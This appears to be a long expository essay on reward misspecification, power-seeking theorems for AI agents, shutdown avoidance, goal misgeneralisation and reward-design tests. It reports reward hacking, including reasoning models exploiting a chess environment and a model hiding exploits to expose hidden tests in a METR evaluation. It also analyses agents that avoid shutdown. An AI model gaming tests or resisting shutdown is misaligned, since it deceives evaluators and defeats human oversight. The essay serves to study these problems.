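Suppose a designer learns a reward function for our robot from past data and tests it on more data of the same kind. The robot has nearly always been careful, so Harm makes up only 0.1% of the data. Proxy B is wrong only about Harm, by 2.01, so its average error on the data is about 0.002. Proxy B therefore does very well on the test, but a patient robot that maximises it chooses the worst policy available.

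Lukas Fluri and colleagues called this an "error-regret mismatch" in 2025. They proved that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. The robot example shows both results. If every state makes up at least 0.1% of the data, an average error below 0.001 means that the errors in all the states add up to less than 1. Help then still has a higher reward than Off or Harm, and the patient robot chooses Careful. But if we keep the limit at 0.001 and let Harm become rarer in the data, Proxy B's average error will eventually fall below it. Regret can still be high because the robot may spend most of its time in a state that is rare in the data, where the error counts at every step.

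Cross and colleagues model an agent whose "optimising power" can grow. As it grows, the agent becomes ever more certain to produce the states that its proxy scores highest. They call a proxy catastrophic if true value then falls to its minimum, whatever optimisation method the agent uses.

When there are finitely many states and people consider none of them perfect, a proxy reward function needs only one mistake to be catastrophic. In the paper's example, an agent sets two railway switches. People give the four possible settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy that agrees on the first three settings but gives the crash a 1 is catastrophic. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a proxy could be catastrophic even if it were right about all but one. People are somewhat safer if they regard many states as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy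 must get all of those wrong too, so with 100 perfect states it needs at least 101 mistakes.

For a continuous world, they suppose a test can limit how often the proxy differs from the true value by more than some tolerance. They prove that some catastrophic proxy will always pass, however strict the test. To construct one, they add a very thin spike to the true value function at its lowest point.

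This result depends mainly on two assumptions: the agent can reach the state with the spike, and the spike can be as thin as we like. In an MDP, an error in a state the agent can't reach is harmless. The second assumption fails if the functions can't change too quickly. Suppose the world has one dimension, running from 0 to 1, and neither function can change by more than 10 per unit of distance. Any spike that turns a 0 into a 1 must then be wide enough that the two functions differ by more than 0.1 over at least 4.5% of the world. A test on random states that allowed less disagreement than this would exclude every fully catastrophic proxy. This protection shrinks rapidly as the number of dimensions grows. With ten dimensions and the same limit along each of them, the functions are sure to differ by more than 0.1 only where the distances from the spike along all ten axes add up to less than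 0.045. If the spike is in a corner, this region is about one part in a hundred billion billion of the world.

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be good for people. Calculating the probability of a catastrophe would require a prior distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which they don't supply. A prior that favours simple functions would be a natural choice, but the probability would then depend on the choice of programming language, as orthogonal value does.

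### How much would a designer have to tell the agent?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) do assume a prior in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, and they reach a much stronger conclusion. Under their assumptions, every proxy that carries too little information about what people want leads to catastrophe on average. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy that the designer fixed beforehand. The reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

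One definition of catastrophic performance compares the agent with two uninformed ones. The first follows a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's wishes. A robot like this would probably fall over and lie there, so it is useless but harmless. The second skilfully maximises a reward function chosen without such information, and might rearrange the world into something nobody would want. (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* replaces this second agent with orthogonal value.) Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T, set somewhere between the two agents' performance.

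To keep average performance at T or above, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · [T · log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) · log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward function. Here q is the average true reward that the skilled but uninformed agent produces, plus half its standard deviation. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome that it aimed for.

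The expression in square brackets is roughly T times the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because that outcome is probably unattainable, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the list needs about a billion entries.

With T = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p = one in a billion, the bracket is about 4 bits and the total is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A designer could easily supply that much data. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, and suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes in their example of an agent that maintains a company's software. But for the bracket to reach one terabyte with T = 0.5, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Outcomes that people find even slightly good would have to be that rare among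 those that the skilled but uninformed agent might produce.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about the rewards of the others. Human preferences plainly don't work this way, since someone who likes a city will usually like the same city with one more tree. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The bound is the same except that p is now the chance of attaining *some* outcome in a group.

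The paper argues that p may be just as small for a group of similar outcomes, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If so, grouping them doesn't reduce 1/p. But suppose a group contains a billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable in a deterministic environment. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, and 1/p falls from a billion to about 1.6. The huge bound therefore depends on good outcomes being possible or impossible together in large groups, which the paper argues for informally.

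The danger in this model comes from competence, so limiting the agent's competence can help. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − (a penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies)

where a larger λ means stronger optimisation. They prove that however few bits the designer can send, there is some proxy and some λ above zero with which people do better than they would with any uninformed policy. The theorem requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in how well they really perform. They call this result "Goldilocks' Law".

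The same is true in the restaurant, where an agent that maximises the number of meals does some good if it stops early enough. But the theorem only guarantees that a suitable λ exists. To know when to stop, the owner would have to keep checking the quality of the food, which the proxy leaves out.

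## How common are aligned reward functions, and how does the environment change the answer?

Suppose somebody gives the robot with three choices a reward function without knowing anything about what people want. If the rewards for Help, Harm and Off are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. A third of these reward functions will then lead a patient robot to end up in Help, and are therefore aligned.

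This calculation assumes a particular way of drawing the rewards. Turner and several co-authors weaken that assumption by taking any reward function and counting what happens when they assign the same numbers to different states.

### Counting permutations

Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to Help, Harm and Off in six ways. A far-sighted robot goes wherever it can collect a reward of 3 forever, regardless of the one-off reward at Windfall.

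| Help | Harm | Off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Careful |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Careful |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Grab |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Grab |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stop |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stop |

The robot avoids Off in four of six cases, ending in Help in two of them and in Harm in the other two.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call the set of all such rearrangements the orbit of a reward function. They say that "most" reward functions favour A over B if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour A as strictly favour B. This is a weaker sense of "most" than the everyday one. Take a reward function that is 1 in one of the robot's five states and 0 in the others. If the 1 is at the start or at Windfall, every policy has the same long-run average. One of the remaining three cases favours Off and two favour somewhere else, so Off loses the vote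 by two to one, with two ties. (Only one of the five reward functions is aligned, the one with the 1 at Help. With the 1 at Windfall, a patient robot chooses Grab for the one-off gain.)

The proof works by swapping. Take any reward function that makes Off the best place to stay, and exchange the rewards of Off and Harm. Harm is now the best place to stay. Two different reward functions never become the same one after the exchange, so at least as many members of the orbit favour Harm as favour Off. Exchanging Off with Help gives another set of functions that avoid Off. If the agent has n lasting alternatives to Off, and all the rewards differ, the share of the orbit that avoids Off is

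n / (n + 1)

which is 90% for nine alternatives and 99.9% for 999.

### What the shutdown theorem requires

The theorem about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their long-run average reward in a finite MDP. If an agent can reach at least two states where it can stay forever, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it average optimal to end up somewhere else. If it can reach at least three, the opposite claim, that most reward functions make it average optimal to end up in that state, is false.

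An agent can enter a state where it could stay forever and still end up elsewhere, as when a robot stops in the middle of a room and then moves on. But if designers model shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, an agent that ends up elsewhere has never been shut down. In Turner and colleagues' example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost on the left is about to catch the player. Going left leads to one "game over" screen, while going another way lets the player reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

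Their more general theorem compares two sets of long-run behaviours. The larger set must contain an exact copy of the smaller one after we relabel some states, and the two sets must share no states with the agent's other undominated long-run options. Irregular randomness in the environment can easily prevent an exact match. Another result holds at every discount factor but needs a copy that matches step by step. In our example, Grab goes through Windfall first, so it doesn't contain a step-by-step copy of Stop.

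### Is the robot seeking power?

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. In our notation, it is

(1 − γ) × (the average of V_opt(s) over a distribution of reward functions)

Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the robot's power at the start approaches 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Its power is 1/2 at Off, where it has only one draw, and also at Help, Windfall and Harm. None of its three choices gives it more power than the others, yet it still avoids Off in four cases out of six.

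If the robot could choose between Help and Harm after going through a door, its power behind the door would be 2/3. Going through the door would then be the power-seeking choice, and it would be optimal in the same four cases. Actions that lead to more power are often more likely to be optimal, but not always. In a small environment described by Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals.

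### From avoiding shutdown to causing harm

Nothing in the theorem refers to R_H. Suppose that k of the n lasting alternatives to Off are good for people and the others are bad. With distinct rewards, the shares of the orbit are

- aligned: k / (n + 1)
- harmful: (n − k) / (n + 1)

With nine alternatives to shutdown, 90% of the reward functions in the orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown, however many of the alternatives are good. If eight are good, 80% of the orbit is aligned and 10% is harmful. If only one is good, 10% is aligned and 80% is harmful.

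Turner's 2020 catastrophic convergence conjecture would narrow this range. It holds that unaligned goals tend to have optimal policies that cause catastrophes, because gaining power helps with most goals. A catastrophe here is something that destroys people's ability to get what they want. The argument is that most goals need resources, that resources are limited, and that an agent pursuing its own goal will eventually take resources that others were using. The conjecture is about agents acting in the real world or somewhere similarly complex, so an agent that plays perfect noughts and crosses isn't a counterexample.

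We can build an environment in which this happens. Suppose people use ten machines. The robot can take any number of them, and it permanently sets each one it takes to red or blue. Each machine ends up untouched, red or blue, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible arrangements. If a reward function gives each arrangement a different value, each arrangement is best under an equal share of the reward functions in its orbit. People keep at least five machines in 12,585 arrangements, or about 21%. In the other 79%, the robot takes most of the machines without any reward for depriving people of them.

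But if the machines are scrap that nobody needs, the same 79% of reward functions do no harm. The shutdown theorem applies equally to both cases. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. To get from the theorem to this conjecture, one would have to prove that agents which keep their options open also tend to accumulate resources, and that this accumulation tends to leave people with too little. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents.

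### Agents that cannot affect people

At the other extreme, suppose the robot is on an uninhabited moon and nothing it does affects anybody. R_H is then 0 in every state it can reach, and so is the baseline. Every policy gives people exactly the baseline, so every reward function is non-obstructive, even one that rewards cruelty. The robot can therefore be non-obstructive without trying to help. Under the stricter definition, which requires an improvement on the baseline, no reward function is aligned, not even R_H.

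Turner's post *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower stakes* describes a larger version. The universe has two halves. People live in the left half, and they supply a utility function to a very capable AI in the right half. After that, nothing in one half can affect the other. The AI's utility is the sum of a term for each half:

u(history) = u(left half) + u(right half)

The AI can't change the first term, so it has no reason to seek power over people. This assumes that it cares only about what its actions cause. Under some other decision theories, it might commit itself to a threat against the other half.

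Turner argues that the danger from power-seeking depends on the environment as well as on the AI, so we can't conclude that a clever AI will hurt people just because both exist. He doesn't claim that alignment is easy in this universe. It would still be hard to write down what people value, and training might still produce an AI with different aims.

A commenter objected that the stakes are low only if people don't care about the right half. If they do, a misaligned AI can still ruin much of what they value. Turner replied that such an AI can't kill anyone in the left half, and that most mistakes would leave the right half worthless rather than full of suffering. An AI would need a fairly accurate idea of people before it would create and harm them. If the right half would otherwise have been empty, leaving it worthless is no loss, though it may be a huge missed opportunity.

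Another commenter pointed out that people in this universe can't correct the AI after seeing how it behaves, which rules out many promising approaches to alignment. Turner answered that he wasn't recommending that universe as a setting for thinking about alignment.

### The count depends on how we divide up the world

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither these theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish a strong enough form of instrumental convergence to support the case for catastrophe. Instrumental convergence means that some intermediate aims, such as staying alive or gaining resources, help with a wide range of final goals. Thorstad separates it into three claims of increasing strength: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.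 He gives the example that money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

An optimal agent would rob the bank if its reward function left those values out, but not if the function gave them enough weight. The example therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows how much depends on what the reward function contains.

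Dreamland is Thorstad's most awkward example for the counting argument. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can move around counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the only lasting alternatives are Help and Harm, 98% of the orbit favours Dreamland. The same reasoning as before then implies that most agents would choose to enter Dreamland.

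One could accept this conclusion, but then designers could remove the threat by adding a Dreamland. One could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states about equally, so 98 of them shouldn't count for more than one. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it abandons the way of counting that made a single shutdown state look unattractive.

The second answer seems right, and it affects alignment as well as shutdown. Suppose we divide Help into two states, one with the door open and one with it closed. The aligned share of the orbit rises from a third to a half, although nothing that matters to people has changed. The share of aligned reward functions therefore depends on which differences the modeller represents as separate states, as well as on the environment. Designers also often write rewards in terms of a few features, such as speed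 or distance from a goal. Many permutations of such a function can't be written using those features, so the count includes reward functions that the designer could never have produced.

### Designers do not draw reward functions at random

Suppose a designer has a 98% chance of giving the highest reward to Help, a 1% chance of giving it to Harm, and a 1% chance of giving it to Off. Swapping these probabilities among the three states gives two other distributions, one with 98% on Harm and one with 98% on Off. In two of the three distributions, the robot will probably avoid Off, as the theorem requires. But we can't learn from the theorem which of the three describes the designer.

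Thorstad makes this point about people. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values swapped. Considering dozens of other crimes adds many permutations of values that favor crime, but it doesn't make a decent person any more likely to have been a criminal. He argues that the same should hold for a superintelligent agent with a reasonable capacity to learn values and reasonably good training data.

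Turner and colleagues concede part of this, saying that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The mistakes that matter also needn't look like permutations; Proxy B, for example, gets only one number wrong.

Turner has also argued that reward functions that favour power-seeking can't be much more complicated than others. If a short program computes a reward function that favours shutdown, adding an instruction that swaps some states gives a program for one that favours staying on. If that instruction takes b bits and each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, power-seeking functions must have at least 2⁻ᵇ times as much probability as the others. With b = 20, this is about one in a million, so the guarantee is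 very weak, although Turner expected the true share to be much larger.

Thorstad doubts that designers will have to rely on crude formulas. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone alive tumours for research. Turner had already answered this kind of argument in his thesis, where he argued that an AI may know what people want but will act on that knowledge only if its objective gives it a reason to. The conversation with GPT-4o is some evidence that designers could express an objective in ordinary language, but not that an agent would adopt the objective they meant.

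### A more general argument for seeking power

The theorems about MDPs also assume that agents care about a discounted or average sum of rewards. Christian Tarsney (2025) drops this assumption in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He considers a finite tree of choices and chance events, and an agent that maximises the expected value of any utility function over the final outcomes. The utility function is random, and each assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any permutation of it. He also assumes that every region of possible utilities has nonzero probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

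A lottery here is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a position gives an agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. This can mean several things:

- **Inclusion.** One position offers every lottery that the other does, and at least one more. A random agent is then more likely to choose it than the other.
- **Interiority.** One position also allows the agent to move a little in every direction from any lottery that the other offers. A random agent then chooses it with probability 1.
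- **Permuted inclusion.** One position offers more lotteries only after we relabel the outcomes. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose it, but not necessarily more likely.

Suppose our robot can either stop now or wait, and after waiting it can still choose Help, Harm or Off. If it cares only about where it ends up, waiting is better in four of the six orderings, and it is indifferent in the other two. If it breaks ties with a fair coin, it waits five times out of six.

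Tarsney's example for permuted inclusion shows why giving a branch a larger menu may not make agents more likely to choose it. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of these is the lottery from going up with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. The second appeals only to agents who prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1, and they would have gone down without it. Agents who prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 still go up, so a random agent is equally likely to go either way.

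Survival fits the first of these definitions fairly well. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, which it could usually have got by surviving and doing nothing. Information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it has learned. An agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position. If the position is more powerful in the sense of interiority, the agent will always accept a small enough risk.

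However, most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so neither option offers everything the other does. Tarsney concludes that, without information about an agent's goals, we often can't rank its options by power at all, which limits what instrumental convergence can predict. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Such power would offer almost every lottery, including nearly all those the alternatives offered. But Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that an agent that disempowered humanity might also lose some options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

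### Agents that do not maximise

The counting argument doesn't require an optimal agent. If our robot always goes to the lasting state with the second-highest reward, it still avoids Off in four of the six orderings. The same is true if it always goes to the lasting state with the lowest reward. But if it is scripted to stop regardless of its reward function, it never avoids Off.

Turner's thesis extends the theorems to a wide range of decision procedures that he calls "parametrically retargetable". Roughly, changing a parameter of such a procedure, such as the reward function, can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. He argues that useful training processes are often retargetable, which makes sense if designers want to use the same process for many tasks. He also proves a lower bound on the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking, and this share rises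 as more power is at stake. The extension assumes retargetability instead of optimality, but it still counts parameter settings, so the objection about designers applies to it too.

Turner has since become more cautious about what these results imply. In notes added to his earlier posts, he calls it a misconception to treat a reward function as a trained agent's goal, because during training, reward changes how the agent works. In 2024 he withdrew his endorsement of a post that had used the permutation results to help explain why alignment is so hard. He still considers its technical explanations correct but says its speculation seems wrong. For example, the post suggests that AI systems will commonly hide their real aims during training, which he says nobody has established.

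## What do these definitions say about trained AI systems, and can alignment be tested?

The definitions so far judge a reward function by its optimal policies, but training nearly always produces some other policy. A computer can find the best policy exactly for our robot, which has only three choices, but nobody can do this for a self-driving car or a language model. Training with an aligned reward function can therefore produce a harmful agent, and training with a misaligned one can produce an agent that never does anything wrong.

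### Does training produce an agent that maximises its reward?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the name "objective satisfaction assumption" for the belief that a trained model is an optimum of the objective its designers specified. It splits the model's shortfall from that optimum into three non-negative errors. The model may be unable to represent the best policy (approximation error). Training covers only a sample of the situations the model will meet, and the best parameters for that sample may not be the best overall (estimation error). Training also usually stops before it finds the best parameters even for the sample (optimisation error).

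The assumption holds only if all three errors are zero, so it fails for practically every real system. That alone shows little, because a robot that chooses Careful 99.9% of the time also fails to maximise Proxy A, and nobody would mind. The size of the shortfall isn't a reliable measure of how bad the behaviour is either, since a robot with Proxy B that grabs every time falls only 0.01 short of the maximum over 100 steps.

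Maier and colleagues also argue for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. They rely on theorems about selecting models by a proxy score. If the proxy's errors have a heavier tail than the true goal, the highest proxy scores come mostly from error, and further selection can make people worse off. A heavier tail here means roughly that enormous errors are more common than enormous successes. Maier and colleagues consider this a plausible default, but the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and they accept that nobody can measure the tails for a real system. Stopping training early, one of the limits they suggest, isn't always safe either, since a robot trained under Proxy A may learn Grab before it learns Careful.

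### Reward as a training signal

In 2022 Turner made a more basic objection to treating a reward function as a description of what a trained agent wants. His objection concerned policy-gradient methods, in which an agent tries actions and training makes those followed by a high reward more likely. The agent need not represent the reward or care about it.

A simple version for our robot gives each choice a score s and makes its probability proportional to eˢ. On average, one training step changes a choice's score in proportion to

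(probability of the choice) × (return of the choice − average return)

Take Proxy A at γ = 0.99, where Careful returns 100, Grab returns 10 and Stop returns 0. Suppose the robot starts out choosing Stop 90% of the time, Grab 9.9% and Careful 0.1%. Its average return is 1.09, so the changes are:

- Careful: 0.001 × 98.91 ≈ +0.10
- Grab: 0.099 × 8.91 ≈ +0.88
- Stop: 0.9 × (−1.09) ≈ −0.98

Careful is by far the best choice, but training at first strengthens Grab nearly nine times as fast, because the robot already tends to grab. With exact averages and unlimited training, the robot would eventually learn to prefer Careful. A real robot learns only from the choices it tries, so if it never tries Careful, the return of 100 cannot affect its training.

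Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to the tidying. Turner argued that if the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it has no particular reason to do so, because training has never strengthened a habit of seeking the button. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the optimal policy, but they require the agent to try everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

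Christiano agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything. But he thought that once a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training will tend to select for it. Turner answered that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. Christiano replied that this requires the reward to match the task perfectly, and that it rarely does in practice.

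In 2025 Turner conceded that he had overlooked the effect of pre-training on language models. He wrote that a model could already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning starts, and that reinforcement learning could then strengthen them. He regards the question as empirical.

Both sides can be right about different situations. If the agent encounters situations during training where the reward function does not match the task, training pushes it towards the policies that score highest under the reward function, so it is useful to know what those policies are. Even a well-written reward function exerts no such pressure if the agent never encounters these situations during training.

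### The right reward function and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the standard example, in which an agent earned reward in a video game if and only if it collected a coin. The coin was normally at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The reward function was correct, but the agent's "behavioural objective", in Hubinger's sense, was to reach the end of the level.

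*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows how ordinary training can leave such a goal in place. A mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze, and in most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner does as well as possible in 99% of the mazes and loses at most 1 in each of the others, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. A training process that gets within 0.01 of the optimum may produce this mouse, which would be useless in mazes where the cheese is always somewhere else.

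They then trained agents in three grid worlds and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behavior. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the mouse pursued the wrong goal until this share reached about 10%. The threshold was similar in a game about collecting keys to open chests, where the wrong goal is to collect more keys than the chests need. In a third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, the mouse learned to go for the cheese with a share of only about 1%.

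They studied a remedy in which an adversary tries to pick training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. They prove that if an agent comes within ε of the best possible result against a perfect adversary, it is also within ε of optimal on any mix of the available levels. In the experiments, their strongest adversary, which was given the best attainable return on every level, prevented the failure at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000. But a similar adversary that had to estimate the best return from experience did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys. The method also depends on the reward still being correct in the rare levels, which are probably the ones a designer has checked least.

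An agent's goal can even depend on rewards that it no longer receives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Some learned to find one target, and others to find one and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

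The choices were surprisingly orderly, given that nothing in training had required this. For each agent, a single score per object, fitted to three-quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences for features of the first target persisted after training on the second. When two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change the agent's final preferences. These are small networks in toy mazes, but large language models also go through several stages of training with different objectives, so examining only the latest reward function could miss the effects of the earlier ones.

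Some failures in new situations have nothing to do with goals. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained on Atari games on easier versions of those games. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still after returning the ball, which confuses agents that have learned to judge the ball's height from the paddle's position. About 130 people practised one game each for 10 to 15 minutes and later played an altered version. People did better on 13 of the 15 altered games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of them.

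Blüml and colleagues call these policies misaligned. But missing the ball in Pong looks more like estimation error than goal misgeneralisation, because the agent isn't skilfully pursuing some other goal. The line between the two is hard to draw formally. Marklund and colleagues note that one 2022 definition specifies what makes a policy goal-directed and requires it to earn low reward under the true function, but doesn't specify what counts as low. The baseline could serve as that threshold.

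### A flawed reward function that the agent doesn't exploit

In the opposite case, the reward function is misaligned but the agent never takes advantage of it. Suppose a robot with Proxy B and γ = 0.999 already chooses Careful 99.9% of the time and Grab 0.1%. Grab returns 8.99 more than Careful, but by the formula above, a training step changes Grab's score in proportion to only 0.001 × 8.98, or about 0.009. If the robot never tries Grab, it never discovers the higher return. A robot that learns slowly or explores little could therefore stay careful for a very long time, but that wouldn't make Proxy B safe to give to a better learner.

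More capable systems do find such opportunities. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat with legal moves, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win, whereas a program that could only choose legal moves would have lost.

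The same problem now makes it hard to measure what AI models can do. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a day, and calculated the length of task that it completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the answer depended on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat:

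| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same software set-up.

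Suppose R is the score on the automatic tests, and R_H is whether the model solved the task as intended. The last row of the table then roughly corresponds to R and the first to R_H, and they differ by a factor of more than 20. We shouldn't read this factor as a degree of misalignment. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. It also believes that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats. And METR's scoring rule isn't the reward function that OpenAI used in training. The model may have learned to cheat because a flawed reward function encouraged it, or a good reward function may have generalised badly. (OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, though METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

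### Tests of a reward function

A tester needs to ask a patient version of our robot only two questions: would it rather stay in Help than in Harm, and would it rather stay in Help than in Off? *Value Alignment Verification*, by Brown and colleagues, introduced tests of this general kind, based on the flat-sided region of reward functions described earlier. Each flat side corresponds to an inequality that the tester can check. Our two questions work only if the robot answers truthfully and acts on its answers.

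Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, point out that this approach requires the true reward function and gives only a yes or no. It also considers only optimal policies, while people may care about everything an agent does as it learns. They propose a "trajectory alignment coefficient", which relies on a person's choices instead of R_H. The person compares pairs of trajectories, which are records of the states an agent went through and the actions it took. The tester then compares the returns of the same trajectories under the proposed reward function and discount factor. Let P be the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. Let X be the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is

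(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

It is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Potential-based shaping with the right discount factor doesn't change it, provided all trajectories have the same distribution of starting states.

Suppose a person ranks Careful above Stop and Stop above Grab. At γ = 0.99, both proxies match two of the person's three pairwise comparisons, so both have a coefficient of 1/3. At γ = 0.999, Proxy B matches only the ranking of Careful above Stop, and its coefficient falls to −1/3. But if the sample includes no trajectory in which the robot grabs, only that comparison is left, and both proxies have a coefficient of 1 at either discount factor.

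Including the harmful trajectory may not help much, because the coefficient measures agreement across all pairs, while an optimiser picks the top-ranked trajectory. For example, a reward function might rank 100 trajectories, with no ties, exactly as a person would, except that it puts the worst one first. It disagrees with the person on 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so its coefficient is 0.96, but an agent that maximises it will choose the worst trajectory. This resembles the earlier result that a low average error permits high regret. Distances such as STARC do bound the harm from the worst disagreement, but computing them requires R_H, which the coefficient is meant to avoid.

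The coefficient seems to help people who design reward functions. In the first study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions for a small test environment. Access to the coefficient raised by 41% the rate at which they picked functions that trained good agents, and 82% of them preferred having it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which 11 practitioners chose the eight weights in a reward function for a simulated moon lander. For 15 pairs of video clips, everyone could see which clip an expert preferred and what return their own weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient.

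Agents trained on those six people's reward functions landed on the target in an average of 63% of trials (standard error 18 percentage points), compared with 20% (standard error 20 points) for the other five. If these are standard errors across participants, one person's reward function in the second group must have worked nearly every time, and the other four people's almost never. A few more participants could easily have changed the result.

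The same paper trains reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. It proves that, if the person's choices contain no mistakes, the best models in the limit are exactly the "human-aligned" ones, meaning those that give the preferred trajectory a higher return in every pair in the dataset. If the dataset compares only Careful with Stop, Proxy B is human-aligned in this sense at every discount factor.

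In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) try to ensure that a reward function includes the right things before anyone fits it to human choices. The designer lists the objectives of a task and keeps asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time". The designer then finds a measurable variable for each objective, such as the length of a trip in seconds, and drops variables that others already account for. The reward is a weighted sum of the remaining variables. To find the weights, the designer asks a person to choose between invented trajectories, and each well-chosen question rules out a large share of the remaining possible weights. With two terms, such as time and money, only their relative weight matters, and ten questions that each halve the remaining range reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size.

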